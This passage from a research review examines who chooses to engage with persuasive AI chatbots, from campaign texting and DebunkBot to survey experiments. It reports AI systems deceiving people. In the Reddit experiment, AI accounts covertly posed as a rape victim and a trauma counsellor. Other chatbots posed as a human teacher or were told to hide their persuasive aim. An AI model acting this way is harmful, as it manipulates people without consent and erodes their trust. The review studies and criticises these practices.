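Whether someone counts as choosing a message depends on what else is offered. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues tried offering several kinds of entertainment, but so many people picked entertainment that the main experiment would have needed a far larger sample, so they settled on one non-political option. The 28 percent who picked MSNBC therefore preferred it among only three options, and most people have many more on their phones.

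Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, argues that changing the alternative to the message can reverse an experiment's conclusion. Suppose a message moves the third of people keenest to receive it by 2 points, the middle third by 10 and the most reluctant third not at all. If the alternative is dull, the keenest and middle thirds choose the message, so the average effect is 6 points among choosers and zero among everyone else. If the alternative is a funny video, only the keenest third choose the message, so the average effect is 2 points among choosers and 5 among everyone else. Choosers now look harder to persuade than other people, although nobody's response to the message has changed.

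Srinivasan's solution is to measure willingness by asking participants for the smallest payment they would accept to watch a one-minute advert. A computer then draws a wage at random, and anyone whose price is below the wage takes part and receives that wage. Participants do best to state their true price, because a higher one could lose them a job they would have been happy to do, and a lower one could leave them watching for less than it is worth to them. The researcher then randomly assigns an advert and compares its effects on people with low and high prices. Srinivasan calculates that, under some simplifying assumptions, comparing two such groups takes a third as many participants as a choice design.

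He tried this on 883 Americans, 823 of whom went on to watch an advert. An advert against gun control reduced support for gun control by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, with similar effects on willing and reluctant viewers. An advert for gun control had no clear effect on average, but the most willing third of viewers ranked the issue 0.33 places higher among five political issues after watching it. The interval around that estimate only just excludes zero, and the estimate is one of a dozen comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

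One limit of using a price is that it leaves out people who want more than the amount offered, and they are the most determined to avoid the message. A paid survey participant's willingness to watch an advert for 50 cents may also be a poor predictor of what she watches at home. Srinivasan acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that choices made in experiments, whether between articles or between prices, predict choices outside them.

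### Randomising the offer

Researchers can also run the experiment outside a survey and randomise only the offer. In an *encouragement design*, they randomly select who receives an invitation, a reminder or a payment, and each person decides whether to take it up. The per-invited effect is the difference in outcomes between everyone who received the offer and everyone who did not, regardless of who accepted.

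Dividing it by the extra exposure that the offer produced gives the effect on the people whom the offer brought in:

effect on people brought in = per-invited effect / (share exposed with the offer − share exposed without it)

Suppose 5 percent of people who receive an invitation talk to a campaign's chatbot, and 1 percent of people who receive none find it anyway. If average support for the campaign is 0.2 points higher among the invited, the effect on those who talked to the chatbot because they were invited is 0.2 / 0.04 = 5 points. This figure excludes the 1 percent who would have found the chatbot anyway, even though they may be the most interested.

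Gaines and Kuklinski's formula for the effect on people who choose the message is a special case of this one, in which the group given a choice is the group that gets the offer, and nobody in the control group can get the message. Because their design also includes a group that is forced to receive the message, it can estimate the effect on people who would decline it, which an encouragement design cannot do.

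The division is valid only if the offer changes opinions solely by getting people to receive the message. An invitation to "find out why rents are too high" might persuade some recipients by itself and annoy others. The offer must also not discourage anyone who would have received the message without it.

The result also depends on the kind of encouragement. A free invitation brings in people who are at least a little curious, while a generous payment also brings in people who would otherwise never have come. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used payment to study this second group. In late 2020, the Columbia Journalism Review reports, they recruited roughly 800 regular Fox News viewers who watched less than 30 minutes a month of CNN, a rival channel less favourable to Republicans. These viewers said they watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 percent were Republicans. The researchers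 offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and regularly quizzed them on what they had seen.

The payments ran for 30 days, according to Picot's interview with the two researchers, *Priority Theme Spotlight*. The researchers found that the channels reported or left out information according to whether it helped their side. As the title of Broockman and Kalla's *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* indicates, the Fox viewers learned from CNN and their attitudes became more moderate.

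Hardly any of these viewers would have watched CNN without being paid, so the experiment estimates the message's effect on people who avoid it, not on people who choose it. They watched at home, but the hourly wage and the quizzes make their situation closer to forced exposure than to ordinary viewing. The result is still relevant to Hovland's question because these committed viewers did not entirely resist the message once they watched it. This suggests that their views had gone unchanged at least partly because they had not been watching, and not only because people who avoid a message would resist it anyway.

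### Choice arms and AI

Researchers have used choice designs to study attack ads and partisan news. *Getting the Message?* (Testa, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used one to study arguments from the #MeToo movement. Srinivasan's February 2026 draft review of these designs includes no study of AI persuasion. The three large sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had no choice arm.

Their results therefore cannot show whether the effect of about ten points is larger or smaller among people who would have started the conversation themselves. The experiments on news and adverts don't settle this by analogy, because they disagree about who is easiest to persuade and none of them tested a message that changes in response to its reader. The effect among choosers is also hard to measure precisely when *a* is small. If only one person in a hundred would start the conversation, the margin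 of error is a hundred times that of the forced effect, and the experiment would need 10,000 times as many participants to measure both effects equally precisely.

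## How many people talk to a persuasive chatbot when a campaign approaches them?

In February 2025, Chen and colleagues paid Meta to show people an advertisement inviting them to talk to a chatbot. The advertisement reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but led to only 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. If typing one statement counts as starting a conversation, take-up was 0.4 percent of the accounts reached.

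The following month they offered a $1 gift card to anyone who had a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 248 took part, 102 (1.2 percent) typed at least one statement and 73 (0.9 percent) typed at least two. The other 146 participants never answered the chatbot's opening line. An email address was needed to collect the gift card, and 168 people gave one, so at least 66 of them claimed it without replying to the chatbot.

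Offering a dollar apparently tripled take-up, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two advertisements, so timing or wording may explain part of the difference. The offer also attracted many people who wanted the dollar and had no interest in the conversation.

The whole test cost $464, and a campaign with more money and practice might write a better advertisement. But these advertisements came from a university, and Chen and colleagues note that people tend to respond more readily to surveys from universities than from other sponsors. They therefore suggest their take-up may be close to the upper limit.

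### Chatbots against campaign videos

To estimate what each conversation was worth, Chen and colleagues relied on their two experiments with Prolific participants, which compared chatbots with videos.

The first experiment took place in December 2024 and was about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy. Others talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which either identified itself as an AI or posed as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso.

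The chatbot had an effect of 0.363 points on a five-point scale, almost the same as the video's 0.349. Five weeks later, when about two-thirds of the participants answered again, the effects were 0.206 for the chatbot and 0.196 for the video. It made no difference whether the chatbot posed as a human.

The researchers had picked that video because it had worked unusually well in an earlier study, and it was much longer than a normal campaign advertisement. In March 2025 they therefore ran a second experiment on three issues, using a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. On college fees, the chatbot raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points and the video by 19. On opposing a $15 minimum wage, the chatbot raised it by 12.5 points and the video by 9.7. On letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender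 they live as, the chatbot raised it by 6.0 points and the video by 9.8. Across the three issues, the increases in these shares did not differ detectably between the chatbot and the videos, and the videos did slightly better on the five-point scale.

So less than a minute of video did about as well as a conversation in which the typical participant typed four messages. But in both experiments the chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words in total, and the instructions in the first limited each reply to 60 words. In the later contest with expert persuaders, the AI models wrote about 2,000 words. If more claims make an AI more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues suspect, a wordier chatbot might have done better than the videos, but only with people willing to talk to it.

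### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the videos' effect would survive outside a survey, and 12 answered. The researchers told them that a video had raised support for an immigration policy by 16 percentage points and asked how much of that increase would remain one day after viewing if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent of the increase, with a range from 1 percent to 60 percent.

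The researchers used the lowest answer, 1 percent, arguing that real campaigns usually have minimal effects and that experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. The video in the first experiment had raised support by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. One percent of that is 0.05 points, or one new supporter for every 2,000 views. At the $50 per 1,000 views that practitioners quoted, each new supporter costs $100.

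The estimate for the chatbot uses the full laboratory effect. An effect of 5 percentage points means one new supporter for every 20 conversations. Including the cost of running the model, a conversation cost $3.68 through the unpaid advertisement, $2.64 through the $1 offer and $2.39 on Prolific. The cost per persuaded voter is therefore about $74, $53 and $48, respectively.

Those figures come from the May 2025 preprint. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a range of $48 to $75 from the published version. It gives 5,150 participants for the first experiment, while the preprint's main text gives 5,198. The lower number is probably right, because it is consistent with the preprint's total for the two experiments.

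The range of $48 to $75 compares favorably with $100 only because the researchers cut the video's effect by 99 percent and did not cut the chatbot's. The table repeats their calculation but applies the same *discount factor*, the share of the laboratory effect that remains outside the laboratory, to both.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter, full effect | At 14% of the effect | At 1% of the effect |
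|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskippable video | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $340 | $4,800 |
| Chatbot, through the $1 offer | $2.64 | $53 | $380 | $5,300 |
| Chatbot, through the unpaid advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | $530 | $7,400 |

The published comparison compares the video's cost in the last column with the chatbot's costs in the third. Within any single column, the video is about 50 to 75 times cheaper than the chatbot. The gap would be wider at Google's prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views.

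Chen and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry. It makes sense for setting an upper limit on the threat, because the chatbot is only somewhat cheaper than video even under assumptions that favour the chatbot. But the researchers also call 0.05 points their "best guess" for the video, although the median expert's answer implies 0.7.

The chatbot's laboratory effect should arguably be discounted less than the video's, because a YouTube advertisement can play while the viewer is out of the room, whereas anyone who types a reply to a chatbot has at least read something. But even if the video keeps only 1 percent of its laboratory effect, the chatbot is cheaper only if it keeps roughly half to three-quarters of its own, depending on how the campaign finds people. If the video keeps 14 percent, the chatbot would have to be at least seven times as persuasive as it was in the experiment to be cheaper.

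Some loss is also likely. The researchers compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific engaged with the chatbot more willingly than people from Meta. The $53 figure also counts anyone who typed at least one statement. Requiring two raises the cost to about $73.

The video calculation is biased against the video because it counts part of the effect's decline twice. The experts estimated how much of an immediate effect would remain after a day, but the researchers applied the lowest estimate to an effect that had already been fading for five weeks. A "persuaded voter" is only someone who agrees with a policy on a survey. The preprint calls these people "votes", but neither experiment measured voting.

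### Reaching millions of people

Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots were cheaper but concluded that videos are easier to use on a large scale. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would produce 21,000 new supporters if the ads raised support by 0.05 percentage points. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign whose chatbot talked to all of them would gain 5,500 supporters.

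If 130 million American adults saw the $1 offer on Meta's platforms and responded as the first 8,253 had, about 1.1 million would type at least two statements, and 57,000 would become supporters. That is more supporters than the YouTube campaign would gain, but only because the Meta advertisement would reach three times as many people.

The comparison is fairer if it includes everyone who sees each advertisement. If 0.9 percent of the people invited to chat do so, and the chatbot keeps its full laboratory effect of 5 points, the average effect per person invited is about 0.04 points. Showing someone the video achieves slightly more, 0.05 points, even if the video keeps only a hundredth of its laboratory effect. At the experts' median, the video would achieve about 16 times as much as the chatbot invitation.

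### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

People can start a conversation with a campaign by replying to its text message, without opening another page as they would from an advertisement. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used AI to hold these conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, ran one of these campaigns, though he told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). The systems work from material that the campaign has approved. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about, and only sometimes to change their minds.

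The Republican strategist Eric Wilson says in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* that a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, advises campaigns to introduce themselves in a sentence and ask a question.

The most detailed figures on take-up come from another company, Vector Political. In July, Marty Santalucia, a partner at the company, told KERA News that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. He put the totals at 2.5 million texts and between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. CBS News reported that by late October the company claimed to have sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations per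 100 texts.

The vendor is making these claims about its own product, and they seem inconsistent at first. A reply rate of 5 to 10 percent on 2.5 million texts would mean 125,000 to 250,000 replies, several times the number of conversations the company reported.

One possible explanation is that the company counts texts in one figure and people in the other. If each voter received five texts, 2.5 million texts went to 500,000 people, and a 5 percent response rate would produce 25,000 conversations. Another is that "respond" includes people who wrote back "stop", while "conversation" means a longer exchange. Ten to 20 percent of the 5 to 10 percent who respond is 0.5 to 2 percent, which includes the 1.2 percent. The company's figures don't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

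If Vector sent each voter one text and counts only long exchanges, its take-up is close to that of the Meta advertisements, where 0.9 percent typed two statements for a dollar. If it sent each voter several texts, it reached a larger share of people, but only by contacting them repeatedly.

Repeated contact can make voters less receptive. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes got five political texts a day, told KERA News that they made her "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that campaigns had made texting less effective by overusing it, and she doubted that AI could rescue a channel people already hate. Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* notes that Apple has also introduced filters that can keep these messages out of a user's main inbox. Take-up measured in 2026 may therefore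 be a poor guide to take-up in later elections.

### What a test of AI texting would have to show

A count of conversations doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, and self-selection would distort any case study that compares voters who chatted with voters who ignored the message. A fair test would be an encouragement design in which the campaign doesn't message a randomly chosen set of phone numbers.

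Low take-up limits the effect such a test could find. If 1.2 percent of the voters texted talk to the chatbot, converting all of them would raise support among everyone texted by at most 1.2 percentage points. The total gain could be larger only if the opening message itself persuades people. A vendor who reports a larger gain needs to explain what caused the difference.

A realistic gain would be far smaller. If the conversations raised support by about 13 percentage points among those who took part, as in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 1.2 percent take-up would raise support among everyone texted by about 0.16 points. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that, a campaign would need answers from roughly 1.5 million people in each group. With 5 percent take-up, it would need about 90,000. Few races offer samples that large. Finding no effect in a small trial would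 therefore not prove that the texts failed, and any large effect would probably be due in large part to chance.

### How people judge an AI campaigner

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested whether people turn down these conversations because the other party is an AI. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign was described as using a human or a chatbot to contact people, and whether its stated purpose was to inform or to persuade. No participants talked with the campaign.

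On seven-point scales, participants in both the United States and the United Kingdom rated AI outreach about 0.6 points less acceptable than human outreach. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. But using AI had almost no effect on whether they said they would take part. The difference was 0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in the United Kingdom, and the margin of error rules out a difference much larger than 0.2 points in either direction.

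An open attempt to persuade lowered willingness a little further, by 0.23 points in the United Kingdom and by 0.18 in the United States, where the drop could be due to chance. The researchers had expected people to object most strongly when the persuader was a chatbot, but they found no sign of this. In the United Kingdom, persuasive intent reduced willingness by about 0.43 points when the campaigner was human and by about 0.03 when it was a chatbot.

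These answers are a weak guide to behaviour, because respondents didn't have to act on them. Average willingness was 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in the United Kingdom, just below the midpoint of the scale. In the Meta test, about 99 percent of people didn't start a conversation even when offered a dollar. The comparison between AI and human campaigners is more informative than the averages, because any tendency to overstate willingness should affect both about equally.

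Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also found that in the United Kingdom, willingness to talk to an AI, relative to a human, was higher among people who usually avoid political conversations than among those who don't. The American result was in the same direction but could be due to chance. If the pattern holds in practice, AI outreach may reach some people canvassers rarely talk to.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

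Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. KERA News reports that California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose this in the first text, but most US states have no such rule, according to CBS News. Convos encourages its clients to disclose the use of AI anyway. Its co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns and Elections that some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know, though he called this evidence anecdotal.

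The disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that such a label does little to protect people once they are talking to the chatbot. With a prominent AI label, the chatbot moved people by 13.1 points, about as much as without one. Almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI in either case, and nearly 30 percent of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. More people might mistake a short text message for one written by a human, so a label could be more informative there.

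The persuasive effect halved only when the label came with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim. The researchers estimated that this warning reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. People who saw it argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0. At least among paid participants, the warning made people more resistant during the conversation but did not make them leave sooner.

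People who saw the warning also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties than people who saw only the AI label. Campaigns therefore have reasons to keep quiet about what their chatbots are for, and many already prefer not to discuss the chatbots at all. Santalucia told KERA News that clients want to protect their "secret sauce" and that it was unclear how the public would react.

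## Who seeks out a chatbot or forum meant to change their mind?

Some people choose to visit a website designed to argue with them, or post an opinion online and ask strangers to argue against it. Research on these people grew out of a series of paid experiments in which participants had to have a conversation but could choose its subject.

### Arguing with conspiracy believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American survey participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summed up each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who had described an actual conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above. They randomly assigned some of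 them to three rounds of conversation with the model, which received each person's reasons and was instructed to talk them out of the belief. The rest chatted with it about a neutral subject.

After a conversation of about eight minutes, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. Just over a quarter of the believers ended below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. A second experiment found an effect of 12.3 points, and a supplementary one with less attentive participants found 11. The effect was only 5.8 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

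In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues detected no fading of the change in belief after ten days or two months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than half of the change in political opinions faded within a month. This is speculative, but someone who has learned why a building collapsed may have little reason to unlearn it, while people keep hearing arguments from both sides about policy.

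In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10.9 points in a study without a control group, and the effect was 13.1 points in a study with one. Participants had signed up without knowing that the research was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out, so this was still forced exposure even though they chose the theory.

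In the 2026 experiments, researchers told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, which people who choose to visit a debunking website already know. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points without the announcement. The difference was not statistically detectable, but the study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, a warning that also revealed the chatbot's instructions did weaken persuasion.

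Other participants received one tailored message instead of a conversation, and the message had an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect. That is encouraging for a website whose visitors may not stay long. Even among paid participants, 5 percent of those assigned to the conversation dropped out before the final rating, compared with less than 1 percent of those assigned to the single message.

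The main criticism concerns what a fall in the ratings means. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, psychologist Robbie Sutton of the University of Kent argues that the longings that draw people to conspiracy theories remain after the conversation. Rand himself points out that most participants still believed their theory afterwards.

The team and its collaborators have since extended the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues), and to theories about breaking news, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). These studies share authors with the original, so a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

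The method doesn't guarantee that people end up closer to the truth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used it on people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and the AI argued for the theory in some conversations and against it in others. The researchers chose undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but a public website can't choose its audience this way.

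### Who visits DebunkBot

DebunkBot is a free public version of the experiment, open to adults. Its team is Costello, Rand, Pennycook and a software developer, David Spitz. By early 2026 the chatbot ran on Google's Gemini, according to Bittel's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*.

*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) is the most detailed account of DebunkBot's visitors. Justin Dollman, a researcher to whom Costello gave the data, counted over 30,000 visitors in roughly the first four months. Costello later said that about 65,000 people had tried the bot, in an interview for American University's *AI DebunkBot Effectively Persuades People from Believing Conspiracy Theories*. Rand put the number of visitors at more than 100,000 in Masters of Scale's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*. The figures probably come from different dates, and "visited" and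 "tried" may not mean the same thing.

Most visitors left before finishing. Judging by the scale of Dollman's charts, excluding them cuts the weekly numbers about tenfold. The ten most common theories alone came up about 15,000 times, so perhaps half of all visitors typed in a theory, including many who left early.

Dollman reports the length of the conversations in words, not minutes. Most of the AI's messages were over 400 words, while most of the visitors' replies were under 50. Many replies were just "ok" or "not convinced", and many people said thanks or goodbye in their last message.

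The visitors came largely because of press coverage, especially in the *New York Times*, and they were not typical Americans. Among those who answered the optional demographic questions, the average age was 48, 89 percent were white, 68 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 11.5 percent leaned Republican. More of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma.

The paid experiments suggest this is nearly the opposite of the audience someone running a debunking website would want. In the first of the 2026 studies, 39 percent of the conspiracy believers were Democrats, compared with 52 percent of the people who named no conspiracy theory, and the believers were less likely to have finished college.

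### Believers, testers and worried relatives

Many visitors had no conspiracy belief to change. An AI check found that 44 percent of those who wrote at least a short description had not described a conspiracy theory. The site offered them a conversation about disagreeing with experts instead, but two-thirds continued to the debunking conversation. If everyone who had described a conspiracy theory also continued, about a third of the people in the debunking conversation had not described one.

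Some visitors were curious about the tool itself. A writer for *Tech & Learning* tried DebunkBot on several theories before recommending it for lessons. Six percent of the visitors in Dollman's analysis rated their belief in their theory at 0 both before and after the conversation, so they presumably came to watch the bot work. Others claimed to believe the parody theory that birds aren't real.

Other visitors may enter a belief held by someone they know. Rand encourages this, and told Masters of Scale that people can prepare for a Thanksgiving argument by typing in what a relative says and seeing how the bot answers. He told The Wall Street Journal that it was even better to hand the believer the phone.

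The survey Dollman describes has no question about whose belief it is or why the person came, so the number of visitors in each group is unknown. Adding a single question would help a great deal, because the ratings are a poor substitute. The most common pattern, at 9 percent, was 100 before and 100 after, which could come from committed believers, pranksters or people answering as a relative would.

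### Did the visitors change their minds?

Of the visitors Dollman analysed, 61 percent became less certain of their theory, 17 percent became more certain and 23 percent did not change. Rand said on the podcast Masters of Scale that visitors changed their beliefs "as much or more" than the paid participants, but he gave no figures.

Even if he is right, the comparison is between people who finished the conversation on the website and nearly everyone assigned to it in the experiment. Suppose 1,000 believers start a conversation on the website. A hundred find it convincing and stay to the end, and their belief drops by 20 points. The other 900 leave with their beliefs unchanged. The average drop is 20 points among those who finished but only 2 points among everyone who started.

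The website also had no control group, and about a third of users refused to let the researchers use their data. Dollman suspects that people wary enough to refuse are the ones researchers would most like to study. On the other hand, some features of the site could hide real persuasion. Visitors who start at 0 cannot go lower, and the home page invites people to test their beliefs against an AI, which Dollman thinks encourages them to treat keeping their beliefs as winning.

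### Other public bots

Rand, Pennycook and Costello's *Human-AI dialogue research* links to two more bots that anyone can use. One addresses scepticism about climate change, and the other answers parents' concerns about the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that causes cervical cancer. The list gives no usage figures for either.

In 2020 the International Fact-Checking Network ran FactChat, an election chatbot on WhatsApp that searched more than 620 articles by American fact-checkers. Poynter (2020), the institute that houses the network, reported 3,350 searches for "Trump" and 2,700 for "Biden". These counts show demand for information about the candidates but not the users' political views, since a search for "Trump" could come from a supporter, an opponent or someone who was neither.

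People also ask AI systems to check social media posts. *@Grok Is This True?* studied these requests on X, where users can tag Grok, the chatbot made by the site's owner, or a rival from Perplexity. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. For Democrats at least, this often means checking a claim from the other side rather than asking to have their own minds changed. The two bots gave strongly conflicting ratings to 13.6 percent of the posts that both rated, so the answer can depend on which bot a person asks.

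### The Reddit experiment

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their view, even partly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these discussions.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, an unreviewed summary, describes the experiment. For each suitable post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it before it went online. The researchers randomly assigned posts to three versions of the AI. One received only the post. A second also received another AI's guesses at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their past comments. The third had extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

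Comments from the basic version earned deltas 17 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the personalised version, 9 percent for the version with extra training and 3 percent for humans. Personal information made little difference, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The comparison with humans is weaker than the one between the three versions, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. The human figure includes every comment, however hasty, from anyone who replied, while each AI comment was chosen over 15 others. Experienced members who had already earned many deltas are a fairer comparison, and the basic version still did better than about 96 percent of them.

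Missing data is another problem. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that later disappeared, which left 478. If the three groups were about the same size and none of the dropped posts would have produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15 percent to about 7 percent, still more than twice the human rate.

A delta is also hard to compare with points on a scale. It is awarded publicly, on a forum built around awarding them, and a poster can give one for a good point without changing their opinion. The researchers did not measure posters' beliefs afterward.

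The forum's members are an unusual audience because they have volunteered to hear the other side and have already written out their reasons. But they volunteered to hear it from people and did not choose to be exposed to AI. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports the moderators' objection that nobody visits the forum to debate an AI or to serve as a test subject.

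### Why the results went unpublished

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and nobody had agreed to take part.

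The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators also objected to the profiling of users and said the team had added personalisation without a further ethics review. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust the forum if they could not tell who was human.

The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the study impossible and that its importance justified breaking the rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but a spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. After Reddit threatened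 legal action, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish.

The false identities are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one. A reader may concede to a supposed abuse survivor out of respect for her experience, and the delta rate cannot separate this effect from the strength of the argument.

### What volunteers can show about everyone else

DebunkBot shows that some people will finish a long argument with an AI without being paid, and the Reddit experiment suggests that people who ask for opposing arguments can find AI-written ones convincing. Neither can show how the same arguments would affect people who would never ask for them. The paid experiments are more useful for that because they include people who would not have visited the website.

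Those experiments give some reason to expect larger effects among volunteers. Costello and colleagues pooled three of them and found that the effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. People who said they were more willing to revise their beliefs also changed more, although they answered those questions after the conversation. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) similarly reports that, among 336 participants, moderate people who were open to others' arguments seemed easier to convince, while some with extreme views resisted changing them.

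But the effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust in AI and 12.2 among those relatively unwilling to revise their beliefs. If that holds outside paid surveys, most believers who stay away from DebunkBot could still be persuaded. The most committed believers may be an exception, since they may avoid paid surveys too.

Rand's explanation is that many believers have never heard the case against their theory and are not motivated to look for it. He told The Wall Street Journal that some of his team's unpublished work suggests that when people think they are talking to a human expert, a condescending tone is just as persuasive but makes them less interested in talking. An experiment that required the conversation and measured only belief would have missed this loss of interest.

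## Are people easier to persuade on questions they choose themselves?

Most people take their own questions to a general-purpose assistant, and few visit a website like DebunkBot to have an argument. Whether choosing their own questions makes people easier to persuade than paid participants probably depends on why they ask. Someone who asks because she knows nothing about a subject is less able to challenge the answer than someone who has followed it for years.

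### What people ask when nobody assigns a topic

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80 percent of them. A summary of the study, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, puts practical guidance and writing at about 28 percent each and seeking information at 21 percent. None of these categories is political, but a question about a candidate would presumably count as seeking information, and a request to draft a letter to a councillor as writing.

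*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* counts politics separately. It accounts for about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and ranks 66th of 189 topics, next to home furnishing. The share rose by about 20 percent in states that held primary elections in May, or about one extra political conversation in every thousand. Anthropic reported a similar pattern for 2024, when less than 1 percent of conversations touched on elections, with a spike before the US vote.

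These figures depend heavily on what counts as political. "Where do I vote?" is about an election, but hardly anyone disputes the answer. "Do rent controls work?" is politically contested, but a classifier might reasonably label it as housing or economics. A parent who asks whether a vaccine is safe may think of it as a health question. Counting every contested question would therefore give a higher figure than counting conversations labelled "politics", while counting only questions about candidates would give a lower one.

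A topic's share of conversations also differs from the share of people who ask about it. If every user had 200 conversations a month and one of them was about politics, politics would make up half a percent of conversations, yet every user would have asked about it. Surveys measure the share of people. In a Pew Research Center survey quoted in beSpacific's *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2 percent of American adults said they often got news from AI chatbots and 7 percent said they sometimes did. Together that is about one adult in eleven, though news includes much more than politics.

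Even if only a small share of AI messages are political, their number can be large. ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the title of UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If half a percent of them were political, that would be more than 12 million a day, although ChatGPT's users worldwide may differ from Claude's American users.

Only 3 percent of the political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation, while the rest mostly produced explanations and analysis. The paid experiments suggest that facts and explanations are what change people's opinions, so a voter who never asks whom to vote for may still be swayed by an account of what the candidates have done.

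### Why the same evidence moves some people further

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows why a person's starting belief matters. To get the new odds that a claim is true, it multiplies the person's old odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who thinks a claim is 50 percent likely starts with odds of 1 to 1, and someone who thinks it is 95 percent likely starts with odds of 19 to 1.

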